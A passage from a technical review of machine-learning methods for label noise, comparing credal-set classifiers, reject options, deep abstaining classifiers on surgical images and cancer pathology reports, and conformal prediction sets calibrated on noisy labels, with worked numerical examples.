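The skeptical classifier also had no noise correction, so its intervals could narrow around the wrong value. A credal set that accounted for the known noise rates might have done much better on redrawn labels than the one in the experiment.

### Less training data

In the second experiment, Carranza Alarcón and Destercke reduced the size of the training set. For each of the six data sets, they trained on a random 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of the cases, tested on the rest, and repeated this 50 times at each size. They compared the skeptical rule with the reject option and with partial abstention, Nguyen and Hüllermeier's method, under both a linear and a concave penalty.

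These experiments also varied the classifier. Besides the naive credal classifier, they used imprecise Gaussian discriminant analysis, which models the features of each group as a bell-shaped distribution. The linear version assumes all groups have the same spread, and the quadratic version estimates a separate spread for each. The third classifier was a credal sum-product network, a network of weighted sums and products that represents a whole probability distribution.

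As the training set grew, the skeptical rule approached the precise classifier, while the reject option and partial abstention stayed about the same distance from it at every size. The linear and quadratic discriminant models and the sum-product networks were exceptions. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke conclude that sets of probabilities work better with limited information than rejection or partial abstention.

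The general pattern follows from the rules, since the skeptical interval shrinks as records accumulate and the reject option's band does not. If a referral carries a small penalty and the outcome is partly random, the reject option is better, even with unlimited data.

The two baselines also overlap, because partial abstention with the linear penalty is the reject option with γ = ½ − c. Only the concave penalty adds a different rule, so their agreement is weak evidence that two separate approaches share a fault.

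The exceptions probably arise from how the other classifiers build their intervals. The discriminant models account for uncertainty only in each group's average. They treat the estimated spread as exact, although estimating it takes far more data, especially in the quadratic model. Computing the spread requires at least two training cases per label, so Carranza Alarcón and Destercke could run CAL500 only from 50% upwards. If the imprecision in the sum-product networks comes from an ε-contamination model, whose intervals do not shrink with more data, there is no reason to expect the skeptical rule to approach the precise classifier.

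For the medical data, a 10% training set has 98 texts, so each of the 45 labels has fewer than three positive examples on average. A 90% training set still has only about 24 per label. With 24 positive texts and s = 0.5, each of the 1,449 features divides a label's lower odds by at least 1.02, and together they divide them by more than a trillion. The classifier can therefore hardly ever predict that a label is present, but it can still predict that labels are absent, which is enough for very low incorrectness on these texts.

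### Were the policies equally cautious?

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke report completeness for every experiment, mostly in the appendices. But they plot it separately from incorrectness, with a curve for each parameter value, and no chart compares the policies at equal completeness. A reader could try to match the curves by eye, but the experiments use only five values of γ, with none between 0.45 and 0.5, so often no reject option tested will answer as rarely as the skeptical classifier does.

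The parameters were also untuned. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke say that they did not look for the best s, and they took the same approach to the range of τ, the corresponding parameter of the discriminant models. This avoids the risk of tuning the favoured method and neglecting its rivals, but the results do not show how well each policy would perform if a user chose γ or s on held-out data to meet a target.

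The experiments with damaged labels use only three data sets, all small. With 90% of Flags used for training, each run has about 19 images left for testing. The paper reports very small confidence intervals for the missing-label results, but these reflect repeated splits of the same songs, images and genes, so they are weak evidence of how the policies would rank on another data set.

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke chose not to compare their method with two others. They excluded Antonucci and Corani's 2017 multi-label credal classifier, the closest alternative to theirs, because it aims to get the whole label vector right under the zero-one loss. They also excluded a method by Pillai and colleagues that chooses two thresholds from data, because it maximises the F-measure. This method is a tuned reject option, and some version of it for the Hamming loss would have been a stronger baseline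 than a fixed γ.

Sets of probabilities plausibly do better when labels are missing or scarce, because their intervals depend on the number of records and a fixed threshold does not. The size of the advantage is unknown. The experiment gives little reason to prefer either policy when labels are reversed. The result for redrawn labels could come entirely from a larger s.

### Chains of labels

The experiments above treat labels separately. A classifier chain uses relations between labels without modelling all of their combinations. It predicts the labels one at a time, adding each prediction to the features used for the next. An early mistake can therefore spread, and the order of the labels can change the result. *Multi-label Chaining with Imprecise Probabilities* (Carranza Alarcón and Destercke, 2021) gives an example with two labels. The first has a probability of 0.6. The second has a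 probability of 0.6 if the first is present and 0.1 if it is absent. A chain that starts with the first label predicts that both are present. The overall probability of the second label is 0.4, so a chain that starts there predicts that it is absent. Given that absence, the probability of the first label is also 0.4, so the chain predicts that both are absent.

Their extension lets the chain leave a label open, and it has two versions. Imprecise branching follows every possible value of the open labels and keeps the lowest and highest probabilities it finds. Marginalisation drops the open labels from the chain. Suppose the first label's probability is only known to lie between 0.45 and 0.70, so the chain leaves it open. Under branching, the second label's probability lies between 0.1 and 0.6, and the chain leaves that open too. Under marginalisation, it lies between 0.325 and 0.45, so the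 chain predicts 0 and returns (\*,0).

Branching is more cautious because uncertainty about early labels carries over to later labels in the chain. It also takes little computation with the naive credal classifier. In the worst case, where every label stays undecided, the number of steps is proportional to the square of the number of labels.

Both versions were tested on emotions, scene, yeast, CAL500, medical and enron, a set of 1,702 texts with 53 labels, after 0 to 80% of the training labels had been erased. Set-accuracy replaced incorrectness as a measure. It is the share of cases in which the true vector is among those the partial vector allows, so a prediction that leaves every label open always scores 1. As more labels went missing, set-accuracy rose and completeness fell, with similar trends for both versions.

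On the emotions dataset, with 40% of the labels missing and s = 5.5, set-accuracy was above 65% and completeness below 50%. Very different classifiers could produce these figures. If the classifier leaves three of the six labels open for every song, a set-accuracy of 65% means it gets the other three all right for about two thirds of the songs. If it leaves every label open for half of the songs and predicts complete vectors for the rest, only 30% of those vectors are right. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke say that at high values of s the classifier mostly leaves every label open, so the second case may be closer to the truth.

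They also acknowledge that accuracy was low from the start, especially on yeast. They suspect the cause is the naive credal classifier's independence assumption, which limits what the chain can gain from relations between labels. The study did not include a reject option, so it cannot show which policy is better. It adds some evidence that the trade-off between completeness and errors seen when labels are treated separately also appears when they are linked.

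### Later and related work

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 comparison. The follow-up by the same first author, *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities*, is theoretical and leaves experiments and comparisons with other approaches to future work.

*Using Credal C4.5 for Calibrated Label Ranking in Multi-Label Classification* (Moral García, 2021) compares C4.5, a standard method for growing decision trees, with Credal C4.5, a version that uses imprecise probabilities. Calibrated label ranking turns a multi-label problem into many two-class problems, one for each pair of labels, and a decision tree can solve each of them. Credal C4.5 performed better than C4.5, and its advantage grew with the amount of noise in the labels.

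The credal version scores a split of training records using the least favourable distribution in a credal set. If three records fall into a group and all are positive, ordinary C4.5 assigns the group zero uncertainty. With s = 1, the credal set includes a positive share as low as three quarters, so the credal version assigns it 0.81 bits. Splits that isolate a few mislabelled records therefore score lower, and the tree fits less of the noise.

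This tree always gives a definite answer, so the credal set's benefit to learning does not depend on leaving labels undecided. A reject option might also gain part of the advantage that the skeptical classifier had in the 2022 experiments, if its single probability came from a classifier that discounted small counts. In those experiments, the reject option used probabilities from naive Bayes at s = 0, which does not discount them.

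## Do abstention and set-valued prediction help deep networks trained on noisy labels?

Abstention has helped deep networks most clearly during training, by letting them skip examples that are probably mislabelled. There is much less evidence that it helps them choose which predictions to withhold after training. Experiments with set-valued deep classifiers have mostly used corrupted images rather than corrupted labels, and none shows a clear improvement over a plain confidence threshold.

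### Memorised labels and inflated confidence

The corrected thresholds for a reject option assume that a classifier learns how often each label occurs among similar cases. But a deep network has enough weights to fit the label of each training image separately, even when that label is wrong. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) studies this problem on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators got about 40% of the labels wrong.

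Suppose 20% of X-ray labels are reversed and the disease is obvious in every image of a patient who has it. A network that learned the average label for similar images would give each of these patients a 0.8 probability of disease, and would accept that prediction under the corrected cost c′. A network that memorised the labels gives each training image's label a probability near 1. In the extreme case, it gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. It is then wrong for one patient in five and almost certain every time, so no confidence threshold would separate its errors from its correct predictions.

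Networks can become overconfident even when their training labels are clean. They are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label. A network that already classifies every training case correctly can still lower this loss by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, describes the resulting predictions as overconfident, especially on inputs unlike the training data.

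The usual reject option for deep networks nevertheless applies a threshold to the highest of these probabilities, called the softmax response. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces this method to a 2017 paper by Geifman and El-Yaniv, who choose the threshold so that the error rate on accepted cases stays below a target with high probability. In 2019 they published SelectiveNet, which trains the classifier and the rejection rule together.

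Networks tend to learn simple patterns from the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later, so for a while the mislabelled examples have unusually high losses. Sample selection methods therefore train only on examples whose loss is below a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps more correct labels but also more wrong ones. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* tries to ease this trade-off by tracking how the gap between the network's confidence in the recorded label and in the other classes changes during training, since this gap may improve slowly for a correct but difficult label.

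### Paying to skip a training example

Sunil Thulasidasan and colleagues proposed another way to exploit high losses in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (2019). Their deep abstaining classifier is an ordinary network with one extra output for abstaining. If a is the probability of that output and H is the cross-entropy on the remaining classes, rescaled to sum to 1, the loss for an example is

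(1 − a)H + α log(1/(1 − a)).

The first term shrinks as the network abstains, so a wrong label has less influence on the weights. The second term penalizes abstaining, and α sets the size of the penalty.

If we hold an example's loss H fixed, the abstention probability that minimizes the total loss is 0 when H is below α and 1 − α/H when H is above α. With α = 1, an example whose recorded label has a probability of 0.05 has H = 3.0, so the best abstention probability is 0.67 and the example keeps a third of its weight. The network should abstain only when the recorded label's probability is below e^(−α), which is 0.37 for α = 1. The method is therefore a softer form of sample selection, and it has the same difficulty telling a wrong label from a hard example.

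The abstention penalty α rises during training. The network first trains for a few epochs (passes through the data) without abstaining, while the algorithm keeps a running average of the loss. The algorithm then sets α to a fraction of that average and raises it in equal steps to a final value that the user chose. If α starts at 0.2, abstaining at first lowers the loss on any example whose recorded label has a probability below 0.82. If α then rises to 1, that threshold falls to 0.37, so the network can skip fewer doubtful examples. *Why I'm not Answering* (2020) applies the same classifier to cancer pathology reports, where the algorithm adjusts α to raise accuracy while keeping the abstention rate below a cap.

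The network decides from the image whether to abstain, so the kind of noise matters. If wrong labels fall at random, it can only recognise individual training images whose labels look out of place. For such noise, the 2019 paper uses the classifier to clean the data and reports significant improvements over earlier results on several image benchmarks. If wrong labels are associated with a visible feature, the network can learn that feature. In the earlier example, 40% of blurry X-rays and 10% of sharp ones have reversed labels. For patients whose true diagnosis is clear, a network that has learned how often each label is recorded has an average loss of 0.67 on blurry images and 0.33 on sharp ones. With α = 0.35, its best policy is to abstain with a probability of about 0.48 on blurry images and not at all on sharp ones.

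This filter misses consistent errors. In the earlier case, an osteoporosis code follows every bone scan, so the network can predict the code perfectly and the filter skips none of these examples.

Skipping a training example is a different decision from withholding a prediction from a doctor. A network that has filtered out bad labels during training may still make a prediction for every new case, and the benefit is then higher accuracy with no abstentions. The abstention penalty α controls how much of the training data the network learns from and is unrelated to the cost of a referral.

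### Telling the network how much noise to expect

The original abstention penalty rises until abstaining has little benefit, and by then the network may start to memorise the examples it skipped earlier. In response, Schneider and colleagues (2025) introduced the informed deep abstaining classifier, which takes an estimate of the noise rate as an input. *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Moustafa, Elsafty and colleagues, 2026) gives its penalty as α(η̃ − η̂)², where η̃ is the estimated noise rate and η̂ is the share of the current batch on which the network abstains.

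This penalty is weak near its target. With α = 1 and an estimated noise rate of 15%, a network that never abstains incurs a penalty of only 0.0225. The penalty can also allow too much abstention. If η̂ is the average abstention probability and every example in a batch has a loss of 0.5, an abstention rate of 40% minimizes the total loss. The best rate therefore changes with the loss of each batch, which may explain the wide fluctuations in abstention rate during training that Moustafa and colleagues plotted.

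Their own version works with any loss L, and for each example it is

(1 − a)L + α |log((1 − η̃)/(1 − a))|.

The penalty is zero when the abstention probability equals the estimated noise rate and grows as the two diverge. Its weight α follows a power law instead of rising linearly: α = α_final((e − W)/(E − W))^γ, where e is the current epoch, W the number of warm-up epochs and E the total number of epochs. With γ = 3, the weight halfway through the abstention phase is an eighth of its final value, compared with half under a linear rise.

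As a side effect, the new penalty pushes the abstention probability a up to the estimated noise rate on every example, including clean ones, because below that rate raising a reduces both terms of the loss. If the estimated rate were 0.15, a network that abstained with probability 0.15 everywhere would incur no penalty and filter nothing, because every example would lose the same 15% of its weight. Filtering requires some examples to have a loss above α/(1 − η̃). In a run with 15% noise, the abstention rate of one of the new versions settled at about 15%, but the penalty would produce that rate whether or not the network had found the corrupted labels.

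All the informed versions depend on a good estimate of the noise rate, which Moustafa and colleagues list as a limitation. The method in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* might provide one. It uses a different kind of abstention to estimate error rates from the noisy labels alone.

### Results on surgical images

Moustafa and colleagues tested these losses on segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They used 4,670 frames from cataract operations (CaDIS) and 1,430 frames from keyhole abdominal surgery (DSAD), where about 82% of the pixels are background. They corrupted the training labels by shrinking or expanding the outlines of objects and by switching classes at random, affecting up to 25% of the labels in CaDIS and 15% in DSAD. Each result is an average over five runs.

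The table gives the mean intersection over union, in percent. For each class, intersection over union is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area that either one covers. The table lists each abstaining version after the baseline it modifies. Generalised cross-entropy caps the loss from any one pixel, symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term that tolerates noise better, and the Dice loss measures overlap for a whole class at once.

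| Training loss | CaDIS, clean | CaDIS, 25% noise | DSAD, 3% noise | DSAD, 15% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.0 | 52.3 | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| – deep abstaining classifier | 75.3 | 60.6 | 33.7 | 17.7 |
| – informed version | 75.4 | 58.2 | 32.8 | 16.2 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 73.5 | 55.7 | 33.8 | 14.1 |
| – with abstention | 73.8 | 59.5 | 32.9 | 20.0 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 75.4 | 55.1 | 32.1 | 15.3 |
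| – with abstention | 75.8 | 61.3 | 30.9 | 15.9 |
| Dice | 76.5 | 61.0 | 30.8 | 14.7 |
| – with abstention | 77.0 | 66.4 | 28.6 | 18.1 |

At the highest noise levels, every abstaining version beat its baseline, by 3.8 to 8.4 points on CaDIS and 0.6 to 5.9 on DSAD. The Dice version did best overall on CaDIS. It abstains on a whole class within an image, so it can skip a badly outlined instrument and still learn from the rest of the frame.

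Moustafa and colleagues say their methods consistently outperform the baselines, but the advantage disappears when there is little noise. With 3% noise on DSAD, all five abstaining versions scored below their baselines, one of them by only 0.02 points. On CaDIS, abstention made generalised cross-entropy slightly worse at 5%, 10% and 15% noise. Moustafa and colleagues chose the settings for each loss on validation data at the highest noise level, which favours results at that level. The abstaining versions also had more settings to tune. Based on these figures, a hospital with 5% label errors has little reason to expect a gain from abstention.

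The informed classifier, which knew the noise rate, scored lower than the original at every nonzero noise level on both data sets. The gaps were often smaller than the variation between runs, and the classifiers also differed in their penalty for abstaining, which rose for the original but stayed fixed at α = 1 for the informed one. The label errors were artificial, and those made by real annotators who disagree about the edge of an organ are harder to spot. The scores measure how well the trained networks segment new images, so they are evidence about filtering but do not show whether a network can tell which pixels it should withhold predictions for.

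### Withholding predictions on cancer reports

A deep network can also learn to abstain at test time. In *RISAN*, Kalra, Shah and Manwani (2021) train a two-class network with a built-in reject option whose strictness varies with the input, and they report that it is robust to label noise. Their double sigmoid loss is a smooth form of the double ramp loss, so it should also favor abstaining when labels are flipped and the penalty for abstaining is small.

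The largest application comes from US cancer registries. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, trained and tested a deep abstaining classifier on 1.04 million hand-annotated pathology reports. For each report, the classifier predicts the tumour's site, subsite, histology (tissue type), side of the body and behaviour. The registries require 97% accuracy, so the researchers tuned abstention to reach that figure on the reports it classifies.

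| Task | Classes | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy on answered reports | Reports withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 70 | 91.8% | 97.6% | 17.5% |
| Subsite | 325 | 68.7% | 97.5% | 72.0% |
| Histology | 599 | 78.6% | 97.5% | 78.5% |
| Side of the body | 7 | 91.7% | 97.6% | 21.5% |
| Behaviour | 4 | 98.0% | 97.9% | 0.3% |
| All five together | | 52.2% | 97.5% | 87.3% |

The network met the target on every task, but it withheld many predictions to do so. A classifier that could identify its own errors would reach perfect accuracy on histology by withholding predictions for 21.4% of the reports. *Why I'm not Answering* had already warned that noise in real data makes this practically impossible. If the abstaining network would otherwise have made much the same predictions as the ordinary one, it withheld nearly three correct answers for every error it avoided.

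A network can also meet an average accuracy target while doing badly on rare classes. Of the 9,258 breast cancer reports coded as mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma, the network withheld its answer on 94.1% and misclassified the rest, more than 500 reports. It withheld its answer on 60.2% of the 193,345 reports of ordinary ductal carcinoma, and 98.1% of its predictions of that class were correct.

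Dhaubhadel and colleagues trace the errors to several causes, including label noise. Registrars sometimes take the code from other documents, so the recorded answer does not match the text the network reads. Some classes also contain others. For example, squamous cell carcinoma of the lung is a type of non-small cell carcinoma, but the network treats the two codes as unrelated, and choosing the broader one counts as an error. A set-valued classifier could return both codes, and a score that gives credit for near misses could reward it for this, but the study did not try this approach. The 97% is also measured against the recorded codes, so where more than 3% of them are wrong at random, the network may withhold correct answers.

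The comparison in the table is with a network that never abstains. The natural baseline would be the same network abstaining when its softmax response falls below a threshold, and without that baseline we can't tell how much the special training contributed.

### Sets of probabilities from several networks

Most credal methods for deep learning get a set of probabilities from several networks and must decide which networks to include. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2025) computes each network's relative likelihood, which is the probability it gives the training labels divided by the probability the best network gives them. It keeps the networks whose relative likelihood is at least a threshold. For example, if a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, the best estimate of the probability of heads is 0.6, and 0.5 has a relative likelihood of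 0.82, so a threshold of 0.8 includes the fair coin but a threshold of 0.9 excludes it.

One method first trains a single network as well as possible and treats it as the best. It then trains the others, stopping each at a different relative likelihood between the threshold and 1. Because ordinary ensembles tend to converge on similar answers, each of these networks starts out almost certain of a particular class. The set of predicted distributions therefore covers nearly every possible distribution at first and shrinks as the networks learn.

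The experiments used sentence pairs with 100 human annotations each, CIFAR-10 photographs, and medical scans that radiologists had graded for quality. The training labels were drawn at random from the annotators' answers, so the label noise came from human disagreement rather than corruption. Löhr and colleagues measured how often the credal set contained the full distribution of annotators' answers and how narrow the set was. Lower thresholds gave wider sets that contained the distribution more often, including coverage rates that the only other adjustable method could not reach.

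The wide sets were poor at separating photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs by uncertainty. With a threshold of 1, the method ranked the house number as more uncertain in about 95% of pairs, but with a threshold of 0.2 this fell to 58%, close to chance. The study did not compare the method with a confidence threshold or use the credal sets to decide when to answer or abstain.

Corrupted labels could undermine the method, because it measures a network's plausibility by how well it fits the training labels compared with the best-fitting network. A network that has memorised the wrong labels fits best, so one that has not memorised them receives a low plausibility. Stopping some networks' training early might offset this, since networks tend to fit wrong labels last, but the experiments do not test whether it does.

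### Abstaining on high entropy

*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* adds an abstention step to a credal set from three networks. The classifier abstains if the set's total uncertainty (its highest entropy) is too close to the maximum, and where it can, it reports whether randomness or disagreement between the networks is the main cause. Otherwise it returns the smallest set of labels whose total probability reaches a required level under every distribution in the credal set. Suppose the required level is 0.9 and the three networks give the top two labels totals of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.80. Two labels are enough for the first network but not for the other two. If adding a third label raises the totals to 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95, the classifier returns all three.

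The tests used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with clean training labels. The credal classifier and a plain average of the same three networks both classified 98.1% of the digits correctly. At a required probability of 0.95, the credal classifier's sets had 1.34 labels on average and contained the true digit 99.8% of the time. Sets from the plain average had 1.21 labels and contained it 99.7% of the time, so the larger credal sets were only slightly more reliable.

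Abstention cut the error rate from 1.9% to 0.8% while the classifier still answered 95.6% of the cases. But this result used a quick upper bound on the entropy. With the entropy itself, the classifier almost never abstained, answering 99.96% of the cases. The quick bound adds 1.58 bits to the highest entropy among the three networks, and the abstention threshold was 2.99 bits, so the rule withholds an answer when any one network has an entropy above 1.41 bits. This is a reject option on ordinary network outputs and makes no use of the credal set.

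A second test measured how well an uncertainty score separates wrong predictions from right ones. The credal score ranked a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct prediction 94.7% of the time. A standard measure of disagreement between networks did so 96.1% of the time when applied to the same three networks, and 95.7% when applied to three ordinary networks. The study added noise only to the images, not to the labels. When random noise blurred the digits, the credal classifier's accuracy fell to 47.9%, while a slower Bayesian method that averages over many possible network weights kept 90.3%.

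### Sets from one network run many times

Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so Tran and colleagues get an ensemble from a single one. They use either a Bayesian neural network, which draws its weights at random for each prediction, or a network that switches off a random fifth of its units each time. They run each image through the network 100 times, combine the resulting distributions into one, and choose the set of classes with the best expected score under the utilities described earlier. The prediction is set-valued but not skeptical, because the final choice uses a single distribution.

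One study added heavy random noise to the training images, the test images, both or neither, using CIFAR-10, clothing images and plant leaves, and kept the labels correct. When networks trained on clean images were tested on noisy ones, the accuracy of single-class predictions fell by almost 60% on CIFAR-10 and the leaves. Predicting sets, typically of about two classes, recovered part of the loss. When the training images were noisy, the networks did almost as well on clean test images as on noisy ones, and predicting sets again improved the scores.

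A set-valued prediction can only include the right class if the network gives that class a reasonable probability. Given a noisy photograph of a cat, the Bayesian network trained on clean images gave "frog" a probability of 0.73 and returned only "frog". The same kind of network trained on noisy images returned "cat" and "dog". Tran and colleagues concede that set-valued decisions help only to a limited degree when the test images differ greatly from the training images, and they suggest that sets of probabilities may be better in that situation.

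The baseline classifier always predicts a single class, which puts it at a disadvantage under a score that gives credit for set-valued predictions. A classifier that abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold could have earned some of the same credit, but the main experiments do not include one.

### Rejection against credal sets

| Method | Where the noise was | Compared with a confidence threshold? |
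|---|---|---|
| Abstaining losses for segmentation | Labels, artificial | No, abstention only filtered the training data |
| Abstaining classifier for cancer reports | Labels, from registry coding | No |
| Relative likelihood | Labels, from human disagreement | No |
| Credal evidential classification | Images | Ranking of errors only, and slightly worse than plain ensembles |
| Compact ensembles | Images | No, only with single answers |

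No published study appears to have compared a reject option with credal sets in deep networks trained on corrupted labels. Wang and Chau observe that earlier credal methods for deep learning all assume precise training labels, which may be one reason. The closest test in a deep network is their own on human annotations, where the credal method had almost no advantage over an ensemble. In the closest test with deliberately wrong labels, Nagaraj and colleagues compared disagreement scores with a confidence threshold, but their models were logistic regressions.

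Whether a skeptical classifier built from several networks does better than a single network probably depends on the type of label noise. If labels are wrong at random, networks with different starting weights may generalise differently from the images they memorised. They would then disagree on some new images, which would widen the credal set, and the skeptical classifier would return several labels where a single overconfident network would return one. If the errors follow a pattern that all the networks can learn, the networks will agree on the wrong label and the credal set will be narrow.

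## Can prediction sets keep a coverage guarantee when calibration labels are noisy?

Networks that learn the same errors produce credal sets that are narrow and wrong, but conformal prediction can keep its coverage guarantee even when the model is wrong. It uses held-out labeled cases to calibrate a trained classifier, then returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A classifier trained on bad labels gives larger sets, but their coverage stays at 90% as long as the held-out labels are correct. If those labels are wrong too, the guarantee applies to the recorded label, and the sets may contain the true label more or less than 90% of the time.

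### From scores to sets

The most common version of conformal prediction is split conformal prediction. The user trains a classifier on part of the data and keeps the rest for calibration. A score measures how badly each calibration case's recorded label fits the classifier's output, for example one minus the estimated probability of that label. The user sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold to the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. The prediction set for a new case contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

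With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.78, the set keeps every diagnosis with an estimated probability of at least 0.22. A patient with probabilities of 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.25 for stroke and 0.10 for a fracture gets the set {pneumonia, stroke}.

If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when we sort all the scores, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 0.9. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024) state in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* that, in general, coverage for n calibration cases is at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This coverage is an average over calibration samples as well as patients. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage of a particular threshold typically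 differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and with 1,000 cases by about one.

The choice of score affects which patients get the large sets. With the simple score above, hard cases can have much lower coverage than easy ones. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) proposed an adaptive score that spreads coverage more evenly. A label's adaptive score is the total probability of all labels at least as probable as it is, so the scores for the patient above are 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.85 for stroke and 0.95 for a fracture.

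### How it differs from skeptical inference

A skeptical classifier excludes a label when another label beats it under every plausible distribution (maximality). A conformal set excludes a label when few calibration cases had a recorded label that fitted as badly, so it can exclude one that no plausible model rules out.

Suppose calibration gives a threshold of 0.75, so the prediction set keeps labels with an estimated probability of at least 0.25. The earlier patient whose probability of diabetes lies between 0.51 and 0.53 gets both labels, and the one with a best estimate of 0.80 and a plausible range from 0.45 to 0.95 gets only "diabetes". A skeptical classifier gives the first patient only "diabetes" and the second both labels. For a yes-or-no label, the conformal rule with the simple score and a threshold t of at least one half is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t. Calibration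 uses data to set the range of probabilities in which the rule abstains, so the user doesn't have to name a cost.

Coverage alone is a weak requirement. A rule that returns every label for a random 90% of patients and no label for the rest has exactly 90% coverage. Set size therefore matters as much as coverage.

### Acting only on single-label sets

A hospital might act on a prediction set when it contains one label and otherwise send the patient to a doctor. This gives conformal prediction a reject option, but the 90% coverage guarantee does not apply separately to the cases that the classifier answers. As Clarkson and colleagues point out, the guarantee is marginal, so it need not hold after conditioning on something related to the patient's features. The number of labels in the set is one such quantity.

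Suppose a yes-or-no classifier has 90% coverage and never returns an empty set. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all the errors fall on the single-label sets. If the classifier gives a single label to 70% of patients, its error rate on them is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. The error rate rises to 20% if only half of patients get a single label, and to 50%, no better than random guessing, if only a fifth do. Lowering α, which is 0.1 in this example, also reduces the share of patients who get a single label, so the user has to search for a value that works. The method of Geifman and El-Yaniv controls this error rate more directly.

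Predicting several labels for each patient causes a similar problem. If a hospital calibrates a separate set with 90% coverage for each of 23 conditions, all 23 sets would be right together for only 9% of patients if the errors were independent. Using α = 0.1/23 for each condition guarantees 90% joint coverage, but the method then needs at least 229 calibration records per condition before it can exclude any label.

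### What uniform noise does to the threshold

Suppose noise replaces a share ε of the calibration labels with labels drawn at random from all k classes. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, derive its effect. With probability 1 − ε, the recorded label is the true one, and the set contains it as often as the true coverage. With probability ε, it is a random label, and a set of m labels contains it with probability m/k. Averaging over cases gives

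measured coverage = (1 − ε) × true coverage + ε × (mean set size)/k.

Calibration fixes the left side at the target. With k = 10, ε = 0.2 and a target of 0.9, the following pairs satisfy the equation:

| True coverage | Mean set size |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 0.95 | 7.0 |
| 0.99 | 5.4 |
| 1.00 | 5.0 |

Suppose a good classifier reaches a true coverage of 0.99 with sets of two labels. Its measured coverage is only 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.83, so calibration raises the threshold until the sets average at least five labels. These sets keep the coverage guarantee but are larger than necessary. True coverage can fall below 0.9 only if the sets average more than nine of the ten labels, in which case they contain the true label less often than a randomly chosen label.

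The sets are most oversized when the noise rate ε exceeds the target error rate α, because they must then contain some of the random labels to reach the target coverage on noisy data. Even if they always contain the true label, they need an average of k(ε − α)/ε labels, where k is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, that is 500 labels. The effect is much smaller when ε is below α. With ten classes, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, sets of one to three labels have a true coverage of 93% to 94%, compared with the 90% target.

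If noise flips a share q of yes-or-no labels, coverage measured on the noisy labels is (1 − 2q) × true coverage + q × mean set size. With q = 0.2 and a target of 0.9 for measured coverage, the sets must average at least 1.5 labels, because true coverage cannot exceed 1. Even a classifier that could diagnose every patient correctly would have to return both labels for at least half of them.

### When noisy calibration is safe

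Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argue in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that users rarely need to correct for noise. They prove that calibrating on uniformly noisy labels gives at least the target coverage under conditions that depend on the score. With the adaptive score, the classifier only has to rank the classes in the same order as their true probabilities of being recorded. With the simple score, it has to reproduce those probabilities exactly, and ε can be at most (1 − 1/k)², which is 0.81 for ten classes and 0.25 for two.

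They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. A single annotator disagreed with the majority on about 5% of the images. Calibrating on the single annotator's labels produced larger sets, which covered the majority label about 93% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

Other kinds of noise can push coverage the other way. Correctly labelled cases count equally towards measured and true coverage, so only the mislabelled ones can make the two differ:

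true coverage = measured coverage + (share mislabelled) × (A − B).

Uniform label noise is usually harmless because a random wrong label seldom looks plausible, so the prediction sets for mislabelled cases contain the true label more often than the recorded one. Coverage of the true label can fall below its target when the classifier ranks the wrong labels as more plausible than the true ones.

Einbinder and colleagues found this failure in simulated data with ten classes and 5% noise. Coverage fell below 90% when the noise switched labels between the rarest class and the most common one, although it fell less with the adaptive score than with the simple one. They note that such noise is not uncommon in medicine, where annotators may record a rare abnormality as normal.

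Suppose 10% of patients have a rare disease and the records show half of them as healthy. The classifier was trained on similar records, so its sets contain the disease for 40% of ill patients and "healthy" for 95% of them. If the sets contain the recorded label for 90% of all patients, they contain the true label for 0.90 + 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.95), or about 87%. Overall coverage is only about 3 points lower than measured, but the sets contain the true label for 40% of ill patients, compared with 92.5% of healthy ones.

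No score function is safe against every kind of noise. Einbinder and colleagues prove that for any noise, some score gives lower coverage than it would with clean calibration labels. By the identity above, true coverage can fall below measured coverage by at most the share of wrong labels. This gives a crude protection, so if at most 5% of labels are wrong, a 95% target guarantees at least 90% true coverage. Einbinder and colleagues give a similar correction (the 2022 text prints it with the wrong sign) but doubt that it is useful in practice. Once the share of wrong labels reaches α, the corrected target is 100% and every set contains every label.

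### Correcting the threshold when the noise is known

Solving the uniform-noise formula for true coverage gives the correction that Penso and colleagues use:

true coverage = (measured coverage − ε × mean set size/k)/(1 − ε).

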